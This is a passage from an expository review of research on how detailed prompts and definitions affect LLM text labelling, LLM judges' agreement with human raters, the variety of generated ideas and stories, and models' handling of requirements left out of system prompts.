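| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |

For every concept and every model, changing the definition changed more labels than changing the wording did. One text described about a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school board member to resign. All three models counted it as a protest under a definition that required three participants, but not under one that required 50. The models labeled between 5.5% and 72.0% of the same 3,249 texts as protests, depending on the definition and the model.

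Claude Sonnet 5's 61.0% for fake news is partly an artefact of batching, because the model received up to 50 claims at a time and tended to give them all the same label. The claims were also single sentences, without the facts about their source that some definitions required. For hate speech, no definition led any model to include more than 3.3% of the texts, which left little room for disagreement, so the low figures do not show that the definitions are interchangeable. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline cases of protest and assassination, so the shares for those concepts (and for terrorism, which used the assassination texts) would probably be lower in an ordinary sample.

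Rewording may matter even less than the table suggests. When the researchers reran the same prompt on a small sample of the assassination texts, 12.2% of Sonnet's labels changed, about as many as when they reworded the prompt.

The models did not apply the definitions perfectly. Two definitions of assassination were identical except that the stricter one required the attack to succeed, so any text that met the stricter definition must also meet the broader one. Yet 4.5% to 9.6% of the texts that the models included under the stricter definition did not get the same label under the broader one.

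For a contested category like protest, "Is this a protest?" is an underspecified prompt even if a model answers it consistently. A definition determines which question the model is answering. Without one, the model uses whatever notion of protest it picked up in training. Mamaev and colleagues had no correct labels to compare the answers with, so their results can't show that a definition makes them more accurate.

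Clearer definitions can also help people agree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) rewrote a vague codebook for deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among three human coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between several recent models and those coders reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two older small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

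The improvement among people is probably somewhat inflated, because the three coders were the researchers who had written the new codebook, and they were labelling the same 100 texts for a second time. The result also comes from only one task. But the models had not helped write the codebook, and most of the recent ones still produced labels closer to the coders' labels.

Adding detail to a prompt is less reliable when there are no correct labels to check the results against. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 20 people repeatedly revised their labelling prompts without such labels. After at least four rounds, only 9 of them had improved the model's accuracy.

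## Judging quality with clearer rubrics

A codebook works well as a prompt when annotators have agreed on the labels, but judgements of quality often have no agreed label. Three experts can give the same news summary a 3, a 4 and a 5 for coherence without any of them making a mistake. Researchers now leave much of this scoring to LLM judges. When several judges score the same text differently, a clearer rubric may well make them agree more with one another, but the usual goal is for them to agree with people.

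### Measuring agreement

Suppose an expert and two LLM judges score four summaries from 1 to 4.

| Summary | Expert | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Krippendorff's alpha again sets observed disagreement against chance, but on a graded scale like this one, large differences count for more than small ones. The judges differ by one point on every summary, so their average squared difference is 1. Pairing any two of their eight scores at random would give an average of about 2.86, so

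α = 1 − 1 / 2.86 = 0.65

Kendall's tau looks only at the order of the scores. Four summaries make six pairs, and judge 1 puts five of them in the same order as the expert and reverses one (A and B), so

τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, and a tau of −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Judge 2 reverses C and D instead, so it also gets 0.67.

Now suppose that a clearer rubric leads judge 2 to give the same scores as judge 1. Alpha rises to 1, while each judge's tau with the expert stays at 0.67. The average of the two judges gets slightly worse, because averaging cancels errors only when the judges make different ones. Before the change, the average tied A with B and C with D but put no pair in the wrong order, whereas now it puts B above A.

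Raw percent agreement is a poor substitute for alpha because judges with few options often agree by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calculates that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a common test of chatbot answers, corresponds to only about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. But when scores hardly vary, corrected measures can be low even if judges nearly agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people who scored legal reasoning from 1 to 5 were within one point of each other 87% to 91% of the time, yet their alpha for comprehensiveness was 0.09. Three LLM judges had an alpha of 0.41 on the same criterion, although their scores correlated only weakly with the people's average.

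### Rewriting the disputed clauses

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether disagreement among model judges can show which parts of a rubric need to be clearer. They used three collections that people had already scored: news summaries (SummEval), answers to medical questions (HealthBench) and replies in conversations (USR Topical-Chat). The five judges were three Claude models from Anthropic and one small model each from OpenAI and Google.

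First, an editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the rubrics for summaries and conversations into separate clauses. With HealthBench's 34 criteria, which were already separate, this made 75 clauses. The judges then marked a sample of texts against every clause, and Han and Kim calculated how often the ten possible pairs of judges gave different verdicts. The editor rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to five per rubric but never more than half of its clauses. It worked from the texts the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons, without access to human scores. If the judges had unanimously passed some texts on a clause and unanimously failed others, the editor could also add one or two pairs of passing and failing texts as examples.

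The judges then scored the remaining texts with six versions of each rubric:

- the original
- the same rubric as a list of clauses
- the list with the disputed clauses rewritten
- the list with an equal number of other clauses rewritten
- a rewrite of the whole rubric in one pass
- a published judging prompt

The evaluation took 129,770 requests. The fourth version is the control, since almost any edit that adds examples might make judges agree more. Before the evaluation began, Han and Kim decided to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

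The table compares the original version with one in which the disputed clauses were rewritten. The last column shows agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau for summaries, an average F1 score for medical answers and a rank correlation for conversations, so its rows are not on the same scale.

| Texts | Change in alpha among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
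| Medical answers | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Conversations | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On news summaries, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, so disagreement fell from about 42% to 35% of the level expected by chance. Rewriting the other clauses instead gave an alpha of 0.572. The judges' disagreement was therefore a good guide to which clauses they were reading differently, but settling those differences did not detectably increase their agreement with the experts.

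### What the null results show

A null result is more informative when its interval is narrow. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.50 means that the judges put 75% of pairs in the experts' order. For news summaries, the interval runs from about two percentage points fewer pairs in the experts' order to one point more. This makes a large improvement unlikely but does not show that nothing changed, as Han and Kim warn. They did not run equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

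The medical result is much weaker evidence on whether clearer criteria help. The editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, and these applied to 120 of the 799 test items. To raise the overall alpha by 0.05, the rewriting would have had to raise it by roughly 0.33 on those items (alphas do not simply average, so this is only approximate). The rewriting also added no examples to the five criteria. The interval for the fall in agreement with doctors excludes zero, but Han and Kim ran nine main tests, and the p-value after correcting for this is 0.155.

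On conversations, the rise in alpha may be real but small. Its corrected p-value was 0.070, above the 0.05 threshold. Judges already agreed fairly well on several of the qualities, which left less room for improvement.

Rewriting disputed clauses may also have been worse than rewriting others. Agreement with people was lower than in the control on all three collections, by 0.022 on news summaries, but all three intervals include zero, the one for news summaries only barely. Since the editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, the editor may have favoured readings that those judges already shared.

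### How a clear criterion can fix the wrong reading

Suppose a rubric asks whether a summary is fluent. One judge marks down clumsy sentences, while another counts only grammatical errors. If an editor changes the criterion to "count only grammatical errors", the two judges will probably agree. But if the experts had also marked down clumsy sentences, the judges are now scoring a different quality than the experts did. Reading the judges' explanations won't prevent this, because they don't show what the experts meant. Similarly, programs written from an unclear description can all be based on the same misreading.

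Something close to the fluency example has happened with SummEval. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compares the instructions that different researchers used. The original experts assessed whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One later team told its LLM judges to consider spelling, punctuation and word choice as well, and another gave no definition of fluency. The experts also scored five summaries side by side, while the LLM judges scored one at a time or compared two. An LLM judge could therefore follow its prompt perfectly and still assess something different from what the experts assessed.

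People may also apply conventions that no rubric states. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several judges the same criteria for seven collections of texts scored on graded scales. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human scores. On essays by people learning English, 36.3% of the human scores were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for each of three LLM judges and Jev, a model built to choose among fixed answers. The raters may have made allowances for learners that the written criteria did not mention.

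But wording cannot be the whole explanation. Using the same criteria, Perplexity's Decider, another model of the same type as Jev, matched the human scores on 51.0% of essay ratings, about as often as a typical rater matched the average of the other raters (51.4%). Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain this exception. They list unstated conventions, overly literal reading, shared training and a tendency to avoid top marks as possible causes of the general pattern, but their data do not show which of these are responsible.

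Clearer wording should help when a criterion's meaning is not in dispute. Under one HealthBench criterion, an answer passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check by Han and Kim, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed because it asked follow-up questions, then marked the criterion as met. Rewording a double negative like this would probably bring the judge's decisions closer to people's. But this criterion was not among the five most disputed, so the editor did not rewrite it. A method that selects criteria by disagreement can miss a clause that most judges read the same way, even if they misread it.

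### A gap that depends on the rubric

How closely LLM judges agree with people can vary. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges and three people score the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
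|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |

On task quality, which means meeting requirements that a reader can check, a judge agreed with a person 88% as well as two people agreed with each other. The figure was 66% for hallucinations (invented content) and 58% for linguistic acceptability. On these last two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, so their agreement with one another did not reveal the gap. The judges, answers and raters were the same each time, so the difference must come from the criteria. But only one of the three criteria was checkable, so this is little evidence for a general rule about checkable criteria.

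The geometry in the title is a way of picturing correlation. If each rater's scores, measured from their average, form an arrow with one dimension per answer, the correlation r between two raters is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

r = cos θ

Averaging several judges' scores brings them closer to human scores only to the extent that the judges' errors differ. On task quality, two judges together came slightly closer to the average of two people than a third person did. On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would fall slightly short of one person. The judges' correlation would be about 0.40 against the person's 0.43 for linguistic acceptability, and 0.43 against 0.44 for hallucinations.

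The value of a larger panel also depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 4.8. A majority vote can therefore add very little. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled what students had got wrong in mathematics tutoring sessions. Their kappa with one another was at least 0.755, but their majority vote reached only 0.568 with people, slightly below the best single model's 0.597.

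### Details that bring judges closer to people

Some additions to a rubric help. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to score school essays on 13 criteria, such as organization and word choice. They compared a plain rubric with one that added context and three sample essays that people had scored high, medium and low. GPT-4o's agreement with human scores, measured by tau, rose on all 13 criteria. On word choice for one set of essays, it rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama's results were mixed, and its agreement fell significantly on three criteria.

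Asking about one criterion at a time also helped in most cases. In a separate test, the judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response had followed its instructions. GPT-4o answered yes too readily when it received all the questions at once, and its tau was 0.167. Its tau was 0.464 when it received each question separately.

Huynh and colleagues conclude that complex rubrics tend to lower agreement, but their evidence is weaker here. GPT-4o's tau was 0.437 with the most complex of three overall essay rubrics, and 0.695 and 0.629 with the simpler ones. Each rubric was used for a different set of essays, so the gap may reflect how hard the essays were to score.

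The source of the added detail seems to matter a great deal. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write criteria for long reports by AI research agents. Short examples inside the criteria, such as the name of a relevant policy, raised the F1 score for agreement between the judge and people by 1.2 to 3.6 points. When a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, the score fell by 15 to 22 points. The people had presumably scored the reports against the original criteria, so the judge may have been doing a different task when it used the expanded ones.

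Model-written wording is not necessarily harmful, though. When Han and Kim had their editor rewrite whole rubrics in one pass without adding requirements, agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every collection. Added requirements are more likely to cause harm than new phrasing.

An example essay with a human score shows a judge how people apply the criterion. The examples in Han and Kim's rewritten clauses came instead from the judges' own unanimous verdicts, so they could only reinforce a reading the judges already shared. This may be one reason Huynh and colleagues found closer agreement with people and Han and Kim did not, although the two studies also used different judges and texts. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human scores or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should say.

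Graders may also disagree because the conversation they are judging lacks detail. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and that differences between the criteria accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the medical conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Adding facts about the patient might therefore improve agreement more than refining the criteria would, but probably not by much, since missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation.

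## Generating ideas and stories under tighter instructions

Variety is part of a good response to a prompt for story ideas, though it is unwanted when a prompt asks for the price of a jacket. *Generation Space Size* (2025) also lists poems, brainstorming and pub quiz team names among the requests where variety is desirable.

The view that detailed prompts leave a model less to interpret is most plausible for open-ended tasks such as generating ideas and stories, where researchers can measure how much the responses vary. Kim found that detail made little difference to decision-making, but this result could not test the view because Kim scored responses against a single correct answer.

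### Measuring originality and variety

Much of the method comes from creativity tests for people. In the Alternative Uses Test, a person lists as many creative uses as they can for an everyday object. Each idea can be judged for originality, but variety (or semantic diversity) is a property of the whole set. For a plastic bottle, "planter, watering can, seed tray" is a less varied list than "planter, fishing float, toy telescope", regardless of how original each idea is.

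Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, measured both with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. An idea counts as original if its embedding is far from that of the object. For variety, they combined all of one test-taker's ideas about an object into a single embedding and compared it with those of the other test-takers. If θ is the angle between two embeddings, then

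distance = 1 − cos θ

and the variety of a group is the average distance over all pairs. It is 0 if everyone gives the same answers.

Other researchers group answers that have the same meaning and count the groups. The Vendi score measures the effective number of different items without using fixed groups. It ranges from 1, if all the items are identical, to n, if n items have nothing in common.

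### Ten prompts for one plastic bottle

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and ran each one 100 times per model, which produced more than half a million ideas. An automated scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and the score for each list of ideas was its average rating.

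| Prompt | Average originality | Average number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline request | 3.49 | 58 |
| One example (storing yarn) | 3.48 | 50 |
| Cues to think across art, survival, science fiction and so on | 3.88 | 55 |
| Avoid generic ideas and repeated themes | 3.81 | 24 |
| Analyse the bottle step by step first | 3.46 | 61 |
| "You are the most creative person on the planet" | 3.89 | 20 |
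| Rephrased baseline | 3.63 | 63 |
| One sentence per idea, no titles or colons | 3.51 | 46 |
| Reordered baseline | 3.59 | 55 |
| Baseline with spelling errors | 3.48 | 56 |

The cues, the list of things to avoid and the persona all raised originality, but the example and the prescribed steps did not. The cues raised it for every model, while the average number of ideas barely changed. This is the clearest evidence against the view that guidance stifles open-ended work.

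Haase and colleagues treat the last four prompts as minor variations and find that they performed about as well as the baseline. But the rephrased version scored higher than the baseline for all 12 models. It also asked for ideas "that go beyond typical uses", and this added criterion probably explains the gain better than the rephrasing does. The spelling errors, which changed the text without adding anything, made almost no difference.

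To compare the influence of prompts with that of models and chance, Haase and colleagues split each list's score Y into parts:

Y = μ + αₘ + βₚ + (αβ)ₘₚ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α is the effect of the model m, β is the effect of the prompt p, αβ is the extra effect of combining that model with that prompt, and ε is the variation that remains when the same model gets the same prompt again. They then calculated how much of the total variance each part accounts for.

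| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

These shares depend on which prompts and models the researchers chose. If the prompts had been ten near-copies of the baseline, their share would have been close to zero. A single prompt can also have a large effect even when the share for prompts is small. Prompts account for only 4.2% of the variance in the number of ideas, yet the persona prompt cut the average from 58 to 20 and lowered it for every model. The share is small because the number of ideas varied much more between models than between prompts. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged over 150 ideas per list, while most other models averaged fewer than 50.

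### Format rules and duplicate ideas

The baseline prompt called for each use "with a short description", and many models responded with a title, a colon and an explanation. The format prompt ruled this out, and 99.99% of the resulting ideas contained no colon. The share of ideas that appeared only once in the whole collection was 5.9 percentage points lower than with the baseline. Some common ideas, such as building a miniature greenhouse, appeared word for word more than 100 times.

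Haase and colleagues conclude that restricting the syntax also restricted the ideas. This may be partly right, but they counted duplicates by matching text, ignoring only capitals, spaces and final punctuation. Two models that both suggest a greenhouse will seldom write the same title and explanation, so text matching could miss duplicates in the baseline that it would catch when each idea is a single short sentence. Average originality also did not fall under the format rule. They write that the rule systematically reduced the number of ideas, but seven of the 12 models wrote at least as many as before, and most of the fall in the average came from GPT-5.1. The format rule certainly made the wording more uniform, but it is less clear how much it narrowed the ideas.

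### The best idea and the range of ideas

The persona prompt affected models very differently. It raised Grok 4.1's average originality from 3.52 to 4.39, the highest of any model on any prompt, but Llama 3.3's only from 3.39 to 3.51. Grok 4.1 also produced 66 of the lists in the top 1% for originality, more than half, although it ranked third overall. The threshold for the top 1% was 4.36, slightly below Grok's average with the persona, so most of its persona lists probably scored above it.

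However, the scores are averages over whole lists, so a high score does not mean that a list contains the best single idea. Grok wrote about 10 ideas per list with the persona and 22 with the baseline. If a model puts its better ideas first, stopping early will raise the average without producing anything new. The cues averaged 3.88 with 55 ideas, so a gain like this does not require shorter lists, but shorter lists may still explain part of the persona's gain.

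Someone who needs one good idea and someone who needs a wide choice should also want different things from a prompt. Suppose that with prompt A, one idea in 20 is excellent and the rest are dull but all different. With prompt B, half of the ideas are excellent, but they are all the same idea. The chance of at least one excellent idea in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

with prompt A, and almost 100% with prompt B. Prompt B is better for the first person, even though the second would find little in it to choose from.

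*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) combines quality and variety in one measure. It discards answers that are poor or too close to what the model usually writes, then counts how many distinct answers remain. A model can produce high-quality answers with very little variety. A small model trained with DARLING, a method that rewards both quality and variety, got the highest quality score in the paper's main comparison (93.6 out of 100). But on average, fewer than two of its 64 answers to each prompt were good, unusual and distinct.

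### What entropy implies about added detail

There is a mathematical argument that detail must reduce variety. Entropy measures how uncertain an output X is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

It is 0 if one output is certain, 1 if two are equally likely and 2 if four are. Now let c be a short prompt and u some further details. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, argue that

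H(X | c, u) ≤ H(X | c)

so a longer prompt can only lower the entropy or leave it unchanged. Their proof relies on the fact that learning u cannot, on average, make X harder to predict. The words "on average" are essential. The inequality holds for the average over all the details that someone might add, weighted by how likely each is, but Ruan and colleagues state it for a single pair of prompts, where it can fail.

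Suppose that 99% of people who want a use for a plastic bottle want something for the home, and 1% want a prop for a play. If the prompt specifies the home, a model suggests a planter or a bird feeder, each half the time. If it specifies a play, the model suggests a telescope, a lantern, a rain machine or a puppet, each a quarter of the time. If the prompt does not mention the setting, assume that the model gives a home answer 99% of the time and a stage answer 1% of the time.

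| Prompt | Planter | Telescope | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No setting | 49.5% | 0.25% | 1.09 bits |
| For the home | 50% | 0% | 1 bit |
| For the stage | 0% | 25% | 2 bits |

The average entropy once the setting is known is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 bits

which is below 1.09, as the theorem requires. But the person who mentions the stage gets more variety than the vague prompt offers, and a telescope becomes 100 times as likely. With the vague prompt, it would take about 400 attempts on average to get one.

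Even the statement about averages assumes that the vague prompt produces a faithful mixture, and a language model does not have to behave this way. If it always answered "planter" when the prompt mentioned no setting, the vague prompt would have an entropy of 0, and adding either detail would increase the variety. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether detail narrows a real model's output.

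### Longer prompts for images and stories

Longer, more detailed prompts often narrow the output of image models. Ruan and colleagues took prompts of 250 to 450 words and generated six images from the first sentence, six from the first three sentences and six from the full text. For every model they tested, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell as the prompts got longer. Some of this is inevitable, since a prompt that specifies a silk gown should produce silk gowns. But in their main example, the images also became more alike in features that the prompt did not mention, such as hairstyle and background. Image models generate their output differently from language models, so this is only indirect evidence about ideas and stories.

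Few studies, even in 2025 and 2026, seem to have directly tested how the number of constraints affects the variety of stories or brainstormed ideas. The closest match is *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024), which gave six small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, story prompts with 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints. GPT-4 first wrote a basic story without seeing the constraints, and the small models then had to revise it to satisfy them.

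As the number of constraints rose from 7 to 39, the share that the stories satisfied fell by about 35% for LLaMA-2 and about 20% for Gemma. The variety of the stories mostly stayed level, although LLaMA-2's vocabulary became less diverse. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that two effects may cancel out, because more constraints leave fewer familiar stories to draw on but offer more combinations to choose from.

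This is weak evidence that constraints do not reduce variety. Each model wrote only one story per prompt, so the experiment could not show whether repeated attempts at the same prompt became more alike as constraints were added. One of the two measures, the share of distinct word sequences, can stay the same while plots become more similar. All the models also revised the same basic story, and even the loosest prompt had seven constraints, which may already have caused much of any narrowing.

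### Sameness from vague prompts

Vague prompts may also produce little variety. Wenger and Kenett gave the Alternative Uses Test, with five objects such as a fork and a hammer, to 102 people and seven models from different developers. The models' ideas were slightly more original on average (0.711 against 0.696), but they differed much less between models (an average distance of 0.459) than people's ideas did between people (0.738). Two other creativity tests, both based on lists of words, showed the same pattern.

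Shared habits of phrasing could explain some of this, so Wenger and Kenett repeated the comparison using only one-word answers. The gap shrank but remained, at 0.708 against 0.850. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ more.

Models from different developers thus seem to share strong defaults, much as ten programs written from one unclear description often share the same misreading. Stories show the same tendency. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that larger models and further training make a model's stories more like individual human stories, but the stories still lack the range found across different people's work. *GRADE* (2024) tested 12 image models and found at least one default behaviour in 87% to 97% of the sets of images generated from a single prompt.

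Asking for more variety helps a little. Wenger and Kenett replaced the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" with one that asked for imaginative, bold answers and offered $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well short of the human figure. A system prompt that asked for bland and soulless answers also raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the gain may have come from dropping the usual prompt rather than from asking for creativity.

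In the study of stories, the researchers showed the models all the earlier stories and asked for one that was as different as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but overall diversity hardly improved. The effect of such requests also varies between models. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared marketing ideas with "wild" marketing ideas and found an average distance of 0.474 between the two sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.289 for OpenAI's o3. (This measures how far the ideas moved, which is not the same as how varied they became.)

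### Several specific prompts

Specific directions can have a much larger effect. Albalak and colleagues trained a small model to write a short "primer" for each request, and gave both to a second model. For a story about a time traveller's first impression of a new era, one primer suggested focusing on a single object that should not exist there. The second model described an obsidian tablet threaded with glowing metal, whereas without a primer it had described floating platforms under a shimmering sky.

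The test used 100 open-ended requests, with 64 answers to each. Without primers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 64 answers formed 2.8 clusters on average. With primers, they formed 28.5, and the quality score from an LLM judge rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Across four commercial models, primers multiplied the number of clusters by 4.5 to 10.

This does not mean that one detailed prompt gives varied answers, because each of the 64 answers had its own primer. Ruan and colleagues' mathematics explains why the distinction matters. If a program picks one of several specific prompts at random and C stands for the one it picked, then

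H(X) = average of H(X | C) + I(X; C)

The first term on the right is the variety of answers within each prompt. The second is the mutual information between answer and prompt, which is large when different prompts lead to different answers. Suppose there are 64 equally likely primers, and each always leads to a single answer that no other primer produces. The first term is then 0 and the second is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. The set of answers is as varied as 64 answers can be, even though each prompt allows only one.

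The content of the primers also matters. When an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote them for another copy of itself, the number of clusters rose only from 18.1 to 20.0. After training, it rose to 45.3, but the model's quality score fell from 90.5 to 85.7, so more variety sometimes meant lower quality. Still, someone who wants 20 different uses for a plastic bottle would probably do better to write a few prompts that each name a very different setting, such as a theatre, a fishing boat or a classroom, than to run one vague prompt 20 times.

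## Leaving requirements out, adding them late, or stating them all

A developer's system prompt has to work for every user, whereas someone who wants story ideas can run several prompts and keep only the best results. Yang and colleagues give the example of a travel adviser whose prompt asks for a friendly tone, forbids handling bookings and tells the model to clarify ambiguous preferences, but doesn't mention visas or bad weather. If a user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July, the itinerary may look excellent but leave out the visa requirement, and the user could arrive at the border without a visa.

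The developer could leave visas out and hope the model mentions them anyway, or list every requirement anyone can think of. Yang and colleagues tested both approaches.

### What models do without being told

The study used 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, which were giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Some came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o proposed the others, partly by brainstorming and partly by looking for mistakes in the answers of smaller models. Three people per task then reviewed the requirements and kept any that at least one of them considered important. The 60 requirements therefore include some that many developers would not mind leaving out, such as a section on safety for solo travellers.

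Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, and the prompts rotated through the list so that each requirement appeared in half of them. A program or an LLM judge checked the answers against all 20, including the 10 the prompt left out.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model o3-mini. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But accuracy was 22.6 points lower on average when the prompt left out a requirement, and the largest difference was 93.1 points.

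Models were best at meeting unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary (70.7% of cases). They were much worse at requirements that apply only in some situations, such as the visa warning for trips abroad (22.9%). The true rate for these is probably even lower, because the checker counted a requirement as met whenever it did not apply. For example, if a fifth of users are going abroad, an adviser that never mentions visas still scores 80% on the visa requirement.

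Published prompts often included requirements that models meet anyway. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from those prompts without being told, compared with 21.5% of the requirements that came from studying mistakes. Developers seem to write down what comes to mind easily, which is also what a model is most likely to do by default.

Some of the requirements overlap. One travel requirement is to ask users for details such as their interests, and another is to ask follow-up questions about their preferences. A prompt that states the first has more or less stated the second. Other lines in the prompt therefore probably account for part of the 41.1%, although Yang and colleagues describe the models as guessing the unstated requirements.

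Overlap may also help explain why results depended so much on the rest of the prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was 8.9 points for unstated requirements, more than twice that for stated ones. When Yang and colleagues excluded requirements that conflicted with others, the standard deviation dropped to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones.

### Changes after a model update

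Even if a developer has checked that the adviser mentions visas, it may stop doing so when the model changes. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama-3-70B. Most updates left accuracy on a requirement unchanged or improved it, but 22.9% made it worse. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, when the prompt did not ask for product descriptions that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write them than the May version.

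This pattern makes sense if updates tend to make a model better at following instructions while changing what it does without them. Stating a requirement therefore gives some protection against future changes, even if the current model would meet it anyway.

Finding such a change by reading a few answers is difficult. Suppose that a requirement is relevant to a share r of requests, that the model violates it in a share v of those, and that the developer notices a share d of the violations. To have a probability c of noticing at least one, the developer must read

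N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − r × v × d)

answers, assuming that they are independent. If a fifth of requests involve foreign travel, the model leaves out the visa half the time and the developer never overlooks this, a 95% chance of finding the problem takes 29 answers. If the developer overlooks half of the omissions, it takes 59. Someone who tries six trips would miss the problem more than half the time even with perfect attention, and would have to repeat the exercise after every update.

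### Stating everything, or the right half

Stating all the requirements keeps any from being left out, but the models met them less often when a prompt contained many. They met a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the prompt, accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B.

About 11% of pairs of requirements conflicted, meaning that stating one lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5 points. Asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow, for example, reduced accuracy on related requirements, such as describing how the code handles errors, by up to 41.1 points. But GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points as the list of requirements grew, with no obvious conflict to explain the drop.

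Stating every requirement appears to work better than stating an arbitrary half, so Yang and colleagues' description of it as an anti-pattern seems too strong. A requirement does worse in a long list than on its own, but it may do worse still if the prompt leaves it out. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, accuracy was 83.6% for stated requirements and 59.5% for unstated ones, so stating half would average 71.6% across the whole list. With 19 stated, accuracy on those was 78.5%, though the two comparisons may not cover exactly the same models.

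A well-chosen half may be better than either. Yang and colleagues built an optimiser that treats each requirement as a switch, with rᵢ = 1 if the prompt states requirement i and 0 if it does not. It looks for the combination

r* = the r with the highest f(r)

where f(r) is the average accuracy over all the requirements, stated or not. With 19 switches there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations, and the optimiser could afford to try nine. It therefore used a standard search method that compares the better combinations so far with the worse ones and proposes a new combination that resembles the better ones.

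They also adapted an existing prompt optimiser to use a score based on every requirement. It rewrote the prompt by reordering and merging requirements, and sometimes dropped a few. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Task | 19 requirements stated | Selected requirements | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code explanations | 75.4% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| Travel advice | 80.3% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
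| Product descriptions | 83.5% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Selection raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points, and rewriting by 5.8. Yang and colleagues report that selection also used 41% to 45% fewer tokens, though their results by task give 43% to 51%. Most of selection's accuracy gain came from product descriptions. On travel advice, neither method had an effect clearly distinguishable from noise.

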